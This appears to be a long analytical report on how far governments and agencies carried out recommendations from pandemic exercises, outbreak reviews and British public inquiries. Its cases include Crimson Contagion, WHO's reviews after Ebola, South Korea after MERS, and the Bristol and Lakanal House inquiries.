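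Communication problems in the exercise were mostly practical. State officials could not tell which conference calls to join, and some of their questions went unanswered for all four days. Schools closed at different times in different places, which confused people. The main problem in 2020 was political, so better call schedules would have done little about it. On 25 February a CDC official warned of "significant disruption" to everyday life. The White House then required the agency to get approval for its briefings, interviews and guidance, and CDC could not hold briefings from 10 March to 11 June. HHS had recommended that future exercises examine the political side of managing a pandemic.

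The report's main recommendations went to several different bodies:

| Subject | Recommended action | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Set out how HHS leads, directs and funds a response | HHS, the White House and Congress |
| Funding | Consider a $10 billion contingency fund | Congress and the White House budget office |
| Coordination | Rewrite the federal pandemic plans and agree on a single briefing for the White House | HHS and FEMA |
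| Supplies | Build up domestic manufacturing and decide how to share scarce goods | Mostly unstated; in practice HHS and Congress |
| Communication | Improve guidance and public messages on school closures | HHS, CDC and the states |

The recommendations had no deadlines, and many were only to "consider" something. Several of the most important ones on supplies were not assigned to anyone, which had also been a problem with the actions from Exercise Alice.

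### How much time the government had

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October 2019. The final version is dated January 2020, and its covering memo 9 December. The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 21 January. That left too little time to build mask factories or pass a new law on emergency powers, so we cannot conclude from Crimson Contagion alone that the government ignored advice it had time to follow.

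Officials could have settled smaller matters in a few weeks, such as how to divide scarce supplies between states. They had also known for longer that they had no plan for this. A 2017 internal memo, which the Senate committee's staff obtained, said there was "no plan to prioritize or adjudicate competing requests for scarce resources".

### The surveillance network that Congress required

In 2006 Congress required HHS by law to set up a national electronic network through which health authorities could share information on outbreaks in near real time. The network was meant to connect existing state and federal systems so that officials could spot outbreaks early and track their spread. Congress repeated the requirement in 2013 and 2019.

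HHS had still not built the network when auditors checked in March 2022. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that HHS had met one of the 2019 law's ten main requirements, partly met another and not met the other eight. GAO said this was because HHS had not made the work a priority or put any one part of the department in charge. There was also no official figure for the cost, because HHS had not met the requirement for an annual budget plan, first due in June 2021.

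GAO made 12 recommendations. HHS agreed with ten and said it was still reviewing the other two. All 12 were still open in February 2026. HHS had told GAO in 2023 that CDC and HHS's preparedness office led the work jointly, though no single document set out their roles. It also said it needed more money. By February 2025 HHS was writing an action plan, but a year later it could not say when it would finish.

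HHS has argued that HHS Protect, a data system it already uses, serves some of the same purpose. That is a reasonable point about the technology, but GAO's recommendations mostly concern who is responsible for which steps and by when, much of which HHS could have settled without building anything.

In 2020 several states were still entering Covid-19 data by hand and faxing it, and the federal government began building central systems for test and hospital data only in March. A working data network would have helped once hospitals filled up. It would probably have helped less in February, because very few people were getting tests and laboratories had few results to share.

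### The respirators that the stockpile never replaced

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, sent out about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic. According to press reports in 2020, a federally sponsored task force and the trade association for safety equipment both advised the government to replace them. HHS was responsible for the stockpile, CDC managed it until 2018, and Congress set its budget. Neither the task force nor the trade association could require any of these bodies to act or reply.

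The stockpile never replaced the protective equipment it had sent out, and the Senate committee's staff attributed this to "insufficient funding". This explanation is incomplete, because replacing the respirators would have been fairly cheap. At an assumed price of one dollar each, 85 million respirators would have cost $85 million, and the stockpile's budget was roughly $600 million a year by the end of the decade.

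In the mid-2010s, CDC estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7 to 3.5 billion respirators in a pandemic. At $1 each, meeting the full need would have cost at least $1.7 to $3.5 billion. The stockpile also had to hold treatments for anthrax and smallpox, which have almost no other buyers, whereas hospitals buy masks routinely. A manager on a fixed budget could reasonably have given masks lower priority, as long as someone had checked that hospitals and manufacturers could cope with a surge in demand.

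In January 2020 the stockpile held 12.5 million N95s, less than 1% of CDC's lower estimate, and many had expired. Another 85 million would have raised that to about 6%. The extra masks would have helped hospitals in the worst weeks of March and April, but only if the government had kept replacing them, since manufacturers typically give these masks a shelf life of about five years. Buying them once in 2011 would have counted as implementing the advice, but those masks would have expired several years before the pandemic.

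### Dark Winter, Clade X and other outside warnings

Organisations outside government ran some of the best-known American simulations. In June 2001 a Johns Hopkins University centre and several partner organisations ran Dark Winter, in which former senior officials played the president and advisers during a smallpox attack. The organisers concluded that the country had too little vaccine, that hospitals could not handle a sudden rush of patients, and that leaders did not understand the decisions they would face. The government soon ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, but it did so after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, so the exercise was only part of the reason.

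Clade X, an exercise Johns Hopkins ran in May 2018, simulated the deliberate release of an engineered virus. Its organisers' recommendations included developing the ability to produce new vaccines and drugs within months, strengthening the country's public health system and planning how to use all its hospitals and clinics in a severe pandemic. In 2020 the government and manufacturers produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year. The vaccines relied on many years of federally funded research, most of it done before Clade X.

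Nobody in government had to respond to either set of recommendations, or to those of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former officials that called the country dangerously vulnerable in 2015. The commission later judged in *Biodefense in Crisis* that "little was done" in response. It was assessing the response to its own advice, but a Think Global Health commentary reached a similar view of the previous twenty years, under presidents of both parties. The commentary also lists new laws and national strategies from those years, so successive governments did respond to warnings, but they were much better at writing plans than at making sure the country could carry them out.

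### How HHS tracks what it learns

Federal agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), but they did not routinely examine the results together for recurring problems. By April 2023, GAO had made 155 recommendations to HHS on leading and coordinating the response to health emergencies, and HHS had not implemented 91 of them. The implementation rate was therefore at most 41%, although some of the recommendations were fairly recent.

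After the 2022 mpox outbreak, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) examined how HHS learns from real emergencies. The problems in the mpox response resembled those that parts of HHS had already described in six reviews between 2005 and 2022. Three of the six HHS agencies involved in emergency responses had their own programmes for after-action reviews. Of these, CDC and the preparedness office tracked whether they had fixed the problems they found, but the Food and Drug Administration did not.

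The preparedness office, which had run Crimson Contagion, reviewed only its own performance after an emergency. If it traced a problem to another part of HHS, it might send a memo, but officials told GAO that this was rare. Most of the main recommendations from Crimson Contagion needed action from CDC, FEMA, the White House or Congress, so a system that tracked only the office's own work would have missed many of them.

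GAO recommended that HHS set up a single department-wide after-action programme that includes outside partners such as the states. HHS agreed and had written the procedures by January 2026. GAO counts both recommendations as only partly addressed until HHS shows that it has used the procedures after an exercise or a real emergency.

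## Reviews after real outbreaks: the WHO after Ebola and South Korea after MERS

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates international responses to disease, was shaken by two outbreaks in the decade before Covid-19, and South Korea by one. All three outbreaks led to reviews, but only some of the reviews led to much change. Real outbreaks might be expected to change institutions more than exercises such as Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, because they kill people, cost money and anger voters.

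### The 2011 review of WHO's rules

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that binds almost every country. The current version, in force since 2007, requires governments to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO and maintain "core capacities" such as disease surveillance and laboratories. The 2009 flu pandemic was the first big test of the regulations, and WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review how they had worked.

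The committee's report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011), concluded that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency. Countries had until 2012 to build their core capacities, but only 128 of 194 had answered a recent questionnaire about their progress, and as few as 10% of those said they had finished. The committee called the lack of enforceable sanctions the treaty's most important structural weakness.

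The committee made 15 recommendations, including a reserve of health workers for WHO to send abroad, an emergency fund of at least $100 million and better-resourced national contact points for reporting outbreaks. It assigned eight to WHO, three to countries and four to both jointly. It also set a timescale for each and wanted 12 completed within two years. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, then urged its members to support all 15, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

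These recommendations had the owners and dates that those from Exercise Alice and Crimson Contagion lacked, and the main addressees had endorsed them. But when a recommendation is assigned to "countries", nearly 200 governments share the job and none is accountable for the overall result.

### What had changed by the Ebola epidemic

One recommendation was carried out almost at once, when the Assembly adopted a framework in May 2011 for sharing flu viruses and the vaccines made from them. The review deserves little credit, because governments had been negotiating the framework for several years and were close to agreement when the committee urged them to finish. A simple implementation rate would still count the recommendation as a success.

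The committee had asked WHO to strengthen, within a year, its capacity to handle a long emergency. Instead, WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15.

Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013. Health authorities identified it in March 2014, and WHO declared an international emergency that August. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. A new review committee then went back to the 2011 list. In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), it identified six recommendations that could have reduced the epidemic's impact:

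| Recommendation of 2011 | Lead | Due | Position in early 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build core capacities | Countries | After 2013 | Missing in most countries |
| Give national contact points enough authority and resources | Countries | 2013 | Many still lacked both |
| Strengthen WHO for long emergencies | WHO | 2012 | New emergencies programme under way |
| Base travel and trade restrictions on evidence | WHO | After 2013 | WHO routinely followed up restrictions but could not penalise them |
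| Create a reserve health workforce | Joint | 2013 | Under way |
| Create an emergency fund | Joint | 2013 | Under way |

The committee rated four of the six as only "partially achieved". Even those ratings, which describe the position in 2016, overstate what existed when Ebola struck. WHO set up its emergency fund and started work on its new emergencies programme in 2015, after the worst of the epidemic.

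Reviews differed on how much earlier action would have helped. A UN summary quotes a panel that WHO appointed in 2015 as concluding that the world would have been "in a far better position to face the Ebola crisis". The 2016 committee wrote only that full implementation "could possibly" have reduced the impact, which seems closer to what the evidence supports. For example, under the 2011 design, WHO could draw on the emergency fund only after declaring an international emergency. It declared one for Ebola in August 2014, about five months after Guinea identified the disease, so the fund would have been unavailable when a small sum could have done the most good. Working laboratories and surveillance in the three countries would probably have mattered more, but they were the slowest and most expensive of the six to provide. One study that the committee cited estimated that a South-East Asian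 country of 60 million people would need $151 million to $204 million a year to maintain its core capacities, or roughly $3 a person.

The committee gave two explanations for the inaction after 2011. Few national leaders knew or cared much about the Regulations, and few poor countries could afford to comply with them. The 2009 pandemic had also turned out milder than experts feared, and critics accused WHO of overreacting and wasting money. A real outbreak can therefore weaken the case for preparing if people conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

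### What the Ebola reviews agreed on

By December 2016, various bodies had published more than 40 reviews of the Ebola response. In January 2017, Moon, Leigh and colleagues compared seven of the broadest in *Post-Ebola reforms*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, and checked what had happened since.

The seven reviews agreed on most of the main points. Countries had not complied with the Regulations, and outsiders should check their core capacities because self-assessment was unreliable. Governments and airlines had imposed travel restrictions without good scientific reasons, which punished the affected countries and made it harder to send help. WHO needed a proper emergency operation and more reliable funding, and researchers needed rules for sharing data and samples.

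This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people contributed to several reviews. One of Moon's co-authors sat on one panel and wrote background papers for two others, and Moon herself had directed the study behind one of the seven reports. But the evidence for some of the shared conclusions was strong. In late 2014, WHO's office for the eastern Mediterranean sent independent assessors to nearly all the countries in its region. According to WHO's 2016 review, they found major gaps in many countries that had previously reported meeting their obligations. A review that relied on those countries' own reports would have counted the recommendation on core capacities as implemented there.

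### What was built and what stalled by 2017

The largest change was WHO's Health Emergencies Programme, which began in 2016. It combined staff who had worked separately on outbreaks and humanitarian crises, and an independent committee oversaw it. By the end of 2016, the programme had led WHO's response to Zika, to yellow fever in three African countries and to cholera in Haiti, and about 75 emergency medical teams were on standby.

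WHO also introduced voluntary outside assessments of countries' core capacities. According to Moon and colleagues, 34 countries had undergone one by January 2017, under the new method or its predecessor, and another 31 had one scheduled for that year. This was quick progress on a sensitive matter, although the countries with the most to hide could still decline. An assessment also doesn't by itself fix the weaknesses it identifies. The United States volunteered for one in 2016 and scored well, but in 2020 it could not produce a working COVID-19 test in time.

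The emergency fund existed but had received only $31.5 million of its $100 million target, and WHO had already committed much of that money to current crises. WHO had asked for $1.24 billion for its emergency work as a whole and received about 41% of it.

Several other reforms had hardly moved:

- **Reliable funding.** Members' compulsory dues provided only about a fifth of WHO's budget, and donors could attach conditions to most of the rest. In 2015 governments declined to support a 5% increase in dues, which would have raised the guaranteed share to about 21%.
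- **Powers over travel restrictions.** WHO had discussed standards with the international bodies for trade, aviation and shipping, but none of them had announced anything.
- **Sharing samples.** The 2011 framework covers only flu. In late 2016 a committee that WHO had convened advised against extending it to other diseases, and nobody had started negotiating an alternative.
- **Follow-up.** No permanent, independent body checked what governments and international agencies had done about the reviews.

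WHO's own staff could do much of the work on the emergencies programme and the assessments, and countries could join the assessments one at a time. But higher dues and new rules on samples needed agreement among governments with conflicting interests. A country where a new virus appears wants a share of the vaccines in exchange for its samples, while countries with large drug industries want the samples quickly and with few conditions.

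### The Independent Panel's look back

When Covid-19 arrived, the World Health Assembly asked for another review. The resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response was led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. It began by examining whether earlier recommendations had been followed. Its secretariat collected the work of 16 panels and commissions since the 2009 pandemic. The Independent Panel's *Building on the Past* (2021) reports the secretariat's conclusion that only a "minor part" of those bodies' recommendations had been fully implemented.

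The secretariat did not calculate an implementation rate, and doing so would have been hard. About half the recommendations were as general as "strengthening WHO", so nobody could say when they had been fully carried out. About a third of the panels had reported only since 2019 or had published only interim results, so some of the advice was too recent to judge fairly.

The secretariat also found that the adopted recommendations had all followed a crisis, which drew political attention and brought in new money, and had avoided long negotiations. It looked only at successes, so this finding does not show that every factor mattered. Governments rejected higher dues in 2015, during the same crisis and with the same attention on WHO. The need for negotiation and the availability of money better explain why some post-Ebola reforms succeeded and others failed.

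A recommendation could be adopted and still not achieve its aim. After Ebola, the World Bank created a Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries quickly. The secretariat judged that the facility had failed to fulfil its promise during Covid-19. It allocated its roughly $196 million only in late April 2020, when the disease had already spread almost everywhere.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

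Covid-19 led to some of the reforms that had stalled. In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages until they covered half of its core budget, and they approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025. In 2024 they amended the Regulations. The 2016 committee had advised against this because it thought amendments would take years and distract from implementation. But the funding gains have been fragile. The United States, historically WHO's largest donor, left in January 2026, and members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

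In 2021 the Independent Panel called for a new pandemic treaty within six months, but governments took four years. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a day after a committee approved it by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. The agreement covers prevention, research, supply chains and the sharing of pathogens and vaccines. It expressly gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns or change national laws, so the old problem of enforcement largely remains.

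The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on how they will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they will receive in return. Sixty countries must then ratify it. Under the main text, manufacturers that join the scheme would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests as they produce them, donating at least half of that. The 2011 review proposed that vaccine makers contribute 10% of each production run of pandemic flu vaccine, so governments have been discussing much the same bargain for 15 years.

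Negotiators were due to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but were still working on it that September. Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that the eighth round of talks had just ended, with WHO's director-general calling progress "slow". Cullinan also found that the draft declaration for that week's UN meeting on pandemics contained few practical plans.

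There has been some progress on follow-up. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, reports on whether the world is ready for a pandemic and tracks progress on its own recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to act. In September 2025 the board, the Independent Panel and two other organisations started a survey on how to monitor pandemic risk and readiness in future. The Independent Panel's *The current state of Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response monitoring* (2026), released in April, summarises the survey. These organisations were still gathering ideas for a permanent monitor nine years after Moon and colleagues called for one.

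### What MERS exposed in South Korea

South Korea's MERS outbreak started with a 68-year-old man who came home from the Middle East on 4 May 2015. He fell ill a week later and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors diagnosed MERS on 20 May. One of the people he infected spent three days in the crowded emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where about 80 others caught the disease. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38.

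Hospitals had few isolation rooms, and relatives did much of the nursing on shared wards. At first only the national laboratory could confirm a case. The health ministry refused to name the affected hospitals until 7 June, so patients kept going to them without knowing the risk. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), the country's public health agency, lacked both the rank and the staff to take charge. In June 2015 a joint team of South Korean and WHO experts recommended more isolation rooms, more specialists in epidemics and infection control, and a stronger public health service.

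The government and legislature acted on most of these weaknesses within two years:

| Weakness in 2015 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Secrecy about where patients had been | A law of July 2015 requires the government to publish patients' movements and the hospitals they visited |
| Contact tracing that relied on memory | The same law lets officials obtain phone location data, and later rules cover card payments and camera footage |
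| Too few laboratories able to test | From 2016, regulators could approve new test kits quickly in an emergency |
| Too few isolation rooms | The state paid for more, and from 2017 new rules required large hospitals to install them |
| A weak public health agency | In 2016 KCDC's director gained the rank of vice-minister, and the agency opened a 24-hour operations centre |

The changes continued after the legislature impeached Park Geun-hye, the president who began them, in December 2016. Officials in London had failed to write even the short briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak that Exercise Alice had called for.

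### How South Korea used its new powers in 2020

South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020, within a day of the first US case. On 27 January health officials met representatives of about 20 companies at a Seoul railway station, asked them to develop tests and promised quick approval. Regulators approved the first kit on 4 February, 15 days after the first case, and private laboratories were soon using it. By the end of February the country had tested or was testing more than 90,000 people, many times more than the United States.

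A large outbreak began in Daegu in mid-February, mostly among members of the Shincheonji church. New cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell to 76 on 15 March, without a national lockdown. Contact tracers used phone and card records, and local governments published patients' routes.

Isolation capacity was much less adequate. The government had 198 designated beds in negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from escaping, in 29 hospitals. That would have been plenty for another MERS outbreak, but in early March more than 2,000 patients in Daegu were waiting at home for a hospital bed, and some died at home. The government then moved patients with mild symptoms into dormitories and training centres, a step nobody had planned in 2015. South Korea had prepared most thoroughly for a repeat of its last outbreak, as the British had done with flu.

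The disclosure law also harmed patients' privacy. Some published routes were so detailed that neighbours could identify the patient and speculate about affairs. In March 2020 the national human rights commission objected, and KCDC told local governments to publish less.

### How much of the result came from the reforms

By the end of June 2020, South Korea had recorded 282 deaths from Covid-19 in a population of about 52 million. The reforms it made after MERS are only one possible reason for this low toll.

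South Korea already had universal health insurance, a large biotechnology industry and a public used to wearing masks. A 20-country research project that Cullinan describes found that countries with universal health coverage, social protection and trusted institutions fared better, and it named South Korea alongside New Zealand, Finland and Bhutan. None of the other three had recently had an outbreak like MERS. South Korea was also somewhat lucky in its first wave. More than half the early cases belonged to one religious group, and the government could obtain the group's membership lists, so tracers knew whom to look for.

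Canada's experience suggests that a bad outbreak and a thorough review may not be enough to prepare a country for the next outbreak. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, and the government responded to an expert review by creating a national public health agency the next year. Yet by the end of June 2020, Canada had recorded more than 8,500 deaths from Covid-19, in a smaller population than South Korea's. Seventeen years had passed since SARS and only five since MERS, but the countries differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap in deaths to time alone.

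The case that the reforms helped is strongest for testing, where one can follow the steps from the 2015 failure to the 2016 approval rule to the test kit of February 2020. Ordinary approval could have taken many months. The case is moderately good for contact tracing and weaker for overall deaths, which depended on many other factors.

### One government and 194 members

South Korea passed its disclosure law 47 days after diagnosing its first MERS patient, while WHO's members have spent about ten years on sharing non-flu samples. The obvious difference is that the South Korean government could change the law, pay for the isolation rooms and give orders to its own agency, while WHO has to ask its members for money and permission. South Korea's taxpayers also benefited directly from what they paid for. A government asked to pay for laboratories in another country would get only part of the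 benefit, and can hope that someone else will pay instead.

Of the cases so far, recommendations were followed most fully in South Korea, where a frightening outbreak hit a government that could fix the faults itself. Having one government in charge is clearly not enough, because Britain had that in 2016 and let the Cygnus work lapse. A real outbreak is not enough either if it is as mild as the 2009 pandemic. South Korea is only one case, though, and people study it partly because it succeeded in 2020.

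South Korea's experience also suggests that exercises work better in an institution that has recently had a real scare. According to press reports from March 2020, KCDC ran a discussion exercise on 17 December 2019 in which a South Korean family brings home an unknown pneumonia from a trip to China. The participants, specialists in the agency that would have to do the testing, worked out how to identify and test for a new coronavirus, and they were using their method within weeks.

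## British public inquiries: the same findings repeated

Ministers usually have the power to act on a public inquiry's report, as South Korea's government had after MERS, but they do not have to. The inquiry has normally closed by the time they receive the report. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations* reports that a House of Lords committee objected in 2024 that there is "no systematic means of monitoring implementation", even when ministers accept a recommendation.

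Some judges who chair inquiries would not want to check whether their recommendations are carried out. JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* quotes Lord Gill, who told an earlier Lords committee that a chair's job ends with the report and that implementation is for politicians. That is reasonable for a judge, who may later hear cases involving the same ministers, but it means someone else has to do the checking.

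Parliament's select committees, which scrutinise government departments, could check whether inquiries' recommendations are followed, but they rarely have. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, which made 2,625 recommendations. Select committees had fully followed up six of the 68.

Inquiries have since become more common and much more expensive. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) counted 27 under way in December 2025, the most on record. The average inquiry cost £8.2 million in the decade to 2014 and £69.4 million in the decade after. A few very large inquiries probably account for much of the increase, and inquiries do not record their costs consistently.

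They also take longer, which makes it less likely that anyone will act on the results. During the seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had five prime ministers, and the responsible department had seven secretaries of state. The ministers who set up an inquiry and promise to learn from it have often left office by the time it reports.

### The Thirlwall Inquiry's table

The Thirlwall Inquiry made the most ambitious attempt to find out what became of past recommendations. In August 2023 a jury convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others. The government then asked Lady Justice Thirlwall to examine how the hospital and outside bodies had responded to the deaths. Her inquiry did not re-examine the convictions.

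Thirlwall wanted to know what earlier healthcare inquiries had recommended and whether anyone had carried out the recommendations. She also asked, "What difference did they make?" Her lawyers compiled a table of recommendations from 30 inquiries in England and Wales over three decades. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined* announced the table in May 2024.

The lawyers looked for publicly available evidence on each recommendation. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), they coloured an entry green if they found evidence that somebody had implemented it. They left it blank in any of these cases:

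- the addressee had rejected the recommendation
- there was too little evidence to tell
- work had started but was not complete

McKee and colleagues report that 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations in the table "had been adopted", which is at most 22%. This figure is better understood as the share for which outsiders could find proof of adoption, so it is weaker evidence that governments ignore inquiries than they suggest. An entry may be blank because a hospital changed its practice without publishing anything about it. Many recommendations concern this kind of local practice, and some are decades old, so the documents may be hard to find.

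However, the true figure could be lower than 22%. Public evidence is often a policy document or an official statement, and a hospital can have the right policy without fully implementing it, as with the feeding tubes.

A smaller assessment avoids some of these problems. In March 2024 an expert panel reporting to MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee reviewed recommendations from the inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, where patients suffered serious neglect, and Morecambe Bay, where mothers and babies died after poor maternity care. The government had accepted these recommendations at least nine years earlier, so rejection or lack of time could not explain any gaps. The panel still rated overall progress as requiring improvement. It examined only a selection of recommendations, so its rating is weak evidence about the other inquiries in the table.

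### How the health department marked the same list

In September 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England reviewed the table themselves. Their notes, which the Thirlwall Inquiry published, changed how the recommendations were classified. The new labels included "Implemented — Ongoing", for work still in progress, and "Superseded", for recommendations that later changes had overtaken.

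Three consecutive recommendations from the Bristol Royal Infirmary inquiry show how much the labels matter. The inquiry, led by Sir Ian Kennedy, examined children's heart surgery at the hospital between 1984 and 1995, where death rates were unusually high. It made 198 recommendations in July 2001.

| Bristol recommendation | What the department and NHS England cited | Their label |
|---|---|---|
| 91: Managers should have a regulator and a professional code, like other health professionals | A standards framework for board members, and a new government's promise to regulate managers | Superseded |
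| 92: Clinicians who also manage should have enough protected time for it | A 2003 contract under which consultants' job plans list their managerial duties | Implemented — Closed |
| 93: Clinicians should prove their managerial competence before appointment | Checks on whether directors are fit for their posts, tightened in 2023 | Implemented — Ongoing |

All three labels are generous, though none is obviously dishonest. A job plan can list a consultant's managerial duties without providing enough time for them. The checks cited for recommendation 93 apply to directors, but most clinicians who manage a ward or department are not on the board. An "ongoing" recommendation is unfinished, so the inquiry's lawyers would have left it blank. Anyone who counts every label beginning with "Implemented" will get a higher implementation rate from the same facts.

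The department and NHS England reported that their teams had agreed on every entry. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because they had divided the list, with each mainly responsible for its own recommendations and those of related bodies. They also warned that "implemented" did not mean that the change worked equally well everywhere.

The Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) added these notes to a new version of the table in February 2026. Totals from the notes are not directly comparable with the figure of 302 in 1,400, because the department and NHS England used different labels and left out two Welsh inquiries and the large inquiry into child sexual abuse.

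### Twenty-five years of proposals to regulate NHS managers

"Superseded" makes sense when a recommendation concerns an organisation that no longer exists, such as a health authority abolished in one of the NHS's several reorganisations since 2001. But the NHS still has managers, who still had no regulator in 2024.

| Date | What happened to Bristol's recommendation 91 |
|---|---|
| July 2001 | The inquiry proposes a regulator and a code of practice for managers |
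| January 2002 | The government agrees in part. It prefers a code of conduct, tighter contracts and stronger performance management |
| November 2014 | New rules require NHS trusts and other providers to check that their directors are fit and proper people |
| August 2023 | NHS England strengthens these checks, four years after a review of them |
| September 2024 | The department labels the recommendation "superseded" while "exploring options" for regulating managers |
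| September 2026 | Ministers announce plans for a scheme to bar senior leaders who fail in their responsibilities |

In 2002 ministers said they were refusing the regulator because they did not think self-regulation was practicable for senior managers. They had agreed only in part, so they arguably kept their word by producing a code. The "superseded" label is harder to defend. Under the rules GAO uses in the United States, the recommendation would probably have stayed open, because it still applied and nobody had carried it out.

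The barring scheme in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026) is also narrower than what the Bristol inquiry proposed in 2001. A professional regulator sets standards for everyone entering an occupation, while a barring scheme removes people after something has gone wrong, so even a working scheme would implement only part of the Bristol recommendation.

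Some experts have been able to follow this debate for most of their careers. One witness to the Thirlwall Inquiry, who commented on the department's latest proposals, had also worked with the health policy professor Chris Ham to prepare evidence on NHS management for the Bristol inquiry in 2000.

It is uncertain whether regulation would have prevented much harm. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) describes three executives at the centre of events at the Countess of Chester: a chief executive who had trained as a nurse, the medical director and the nursing director. The last two jobs normally require registration with a professional regulator, yet Thirlwall found that concerns about deliberate harm were not reported to the police for far too long. A barring scheme might do more to limit where managers work afterwards. The chief executive later took a leadership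 role elsewhere in the NHS, and Thirlwall recommended measures to stop managers from moving to new NHS jobs after dismissal for serious misconduct.

Thirlwall's findings in 2026 also resembled Kennedy's in 2001. Kennedy described poor teamwork and a culture that made open discussion difficult. Thirlwall described a gulf between the hospital's leaders and its clinicians, whose early warnings went unheeded. The similarity does not prove that the NHS ignored Bristol, because almost any failure in a large organisation involves poor communication, and inquiries that look for cultural problems tend to find them. The recommendation to regulate managers provides better evidence of inaction because it was specific enough to check.

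### Did inaction after Bristol lead to Mid Staffordshire?

McKee and colleagues cite the Lords committee for two claims about the consequences of ignoring advice. One is that the deaths at Mid Staffordshire might not have happened if the government had implemented the Bristol recommendations. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, the committee's own summary, presents this claim as something the committee had heard. The committee did not investigate it itself.

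Sir Robert Francis's public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, which reported in 2013, covered failings between 2005 and 2009, so the government had more than three years after the Bristol inquiry to act before that period. The two hospitals also shared some problems. In particular, staff at both found it hard to raise concerns, and there was confusion about which outside body was responsible for the quality of care.

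But the failures were quite different. Bristol had a specialist children's heart surgery service with poor results. In Stafford, short-staffed general wards left patients without water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet while the trust was trying to save money. Recommendations about children's heart surgery would have made no difference there.

The government had also acted on part of the Bristol inquiry's advice by then. From 2004 England had an independent health inspectorate, the Healthcare Commission, which investigated the Stafford hospital in 2008 after noticing high death rates. The inspectorate found the problem, but years too late.

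The claim is plausible for some of the harm, but the evidence for it is weak. A convincing case would identify a Bristol recommendation that was not implemented and explain how it would have changed what the Stafford board did. Regulation of managers is perhaps the best candidate, since executives who feared losing their careers might have been more careful about cutting staff, but this is a guess. The number of avoidable deaths is also unknown, and Francis warned that the hospital's mortality statistics could not establish it.

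### Did inaction after Lakanal House lead to Grenfell?

The committee's other claim, that action after the Lakanal House fire might have prevented the fire at Grenfell Tower, is considerably stronger. Six people died in July 2009 when fire spread through Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London. A coroner held an inquest, which is a narrower investigation than a public inquiry, and wrote to the government in March 2013. Her recommendations included:

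- make the official guidance on the spread of fire over a building's exterior clearer
- explain when residents should stay in their flats and when they should leave
- encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in existing tower blocks

The government promised to review the guidance but had not published a new version when Grenfell Tower burned in June 2017, killing 72 people. Contractors had covered the tower in combustible cladding after the coroner's letter, during a refurbishment that ended in 2016. Clear guidance within a year or so of the letter would have reached the people who chose and approved the materials in time for them to choose differently.

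Designers and contractors who failed to check the existing rules might also have missed or ignored revised guidance. The Grenfell inquiry found that the finished walls broke the building regulations already in force and that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products performed in fire tests. The coroner had also asked only for clearer guidance, a weaker measure than the ban on combustible cladding that ministers introduced for tall residential buildings in 2018. Revised guidance would probably have made the disaster less likely, but no one can say by how much.

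Earlier lessons could more plausibly have saved lives once the fire had started. The coroner had separately asked the London Fire Brigade to improve training for commanders and the staff who take emergency calls. At Grenfell, residents were still being told to stay in their flats long after the fire was out of control, and the inquiry concluded that an earlier evacuation would have saved lives.

The delays continued after Grenfell. The inquiry's first report, in October 2019, recommended evacuation plans for residents who could not leave a building unaided. According to Saunders Law's *Public inquiry recommendations*, INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, complained that recommendations from that report, including some on evacuating disabled people, were still unimplemented about five years later. Regulations on evacuation plans for such residents took effect in April 2026.

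Both claims are also weaker because campaigners and committees chose them with hindsight. After a disaster, people search old reports for warnings and usually find some among thousands of recommendations. Nobody lists the recommendations that governments ignored without harm. This objection applies less to the Lakanal House case, because the coroner's advice concerned the same hazard in the same type of building, and the government had agreed to review the guidance.

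### Attempts to follow up inquiry recommendations

The Lords committee proposed a new parliamentary committee to monitor how governments respond to inquiries. It could call ministers to explain themselves and, unlike select committees, would not have to choose between following up an old inquiry and examining current events. But it would depend on government departments for much of its information.

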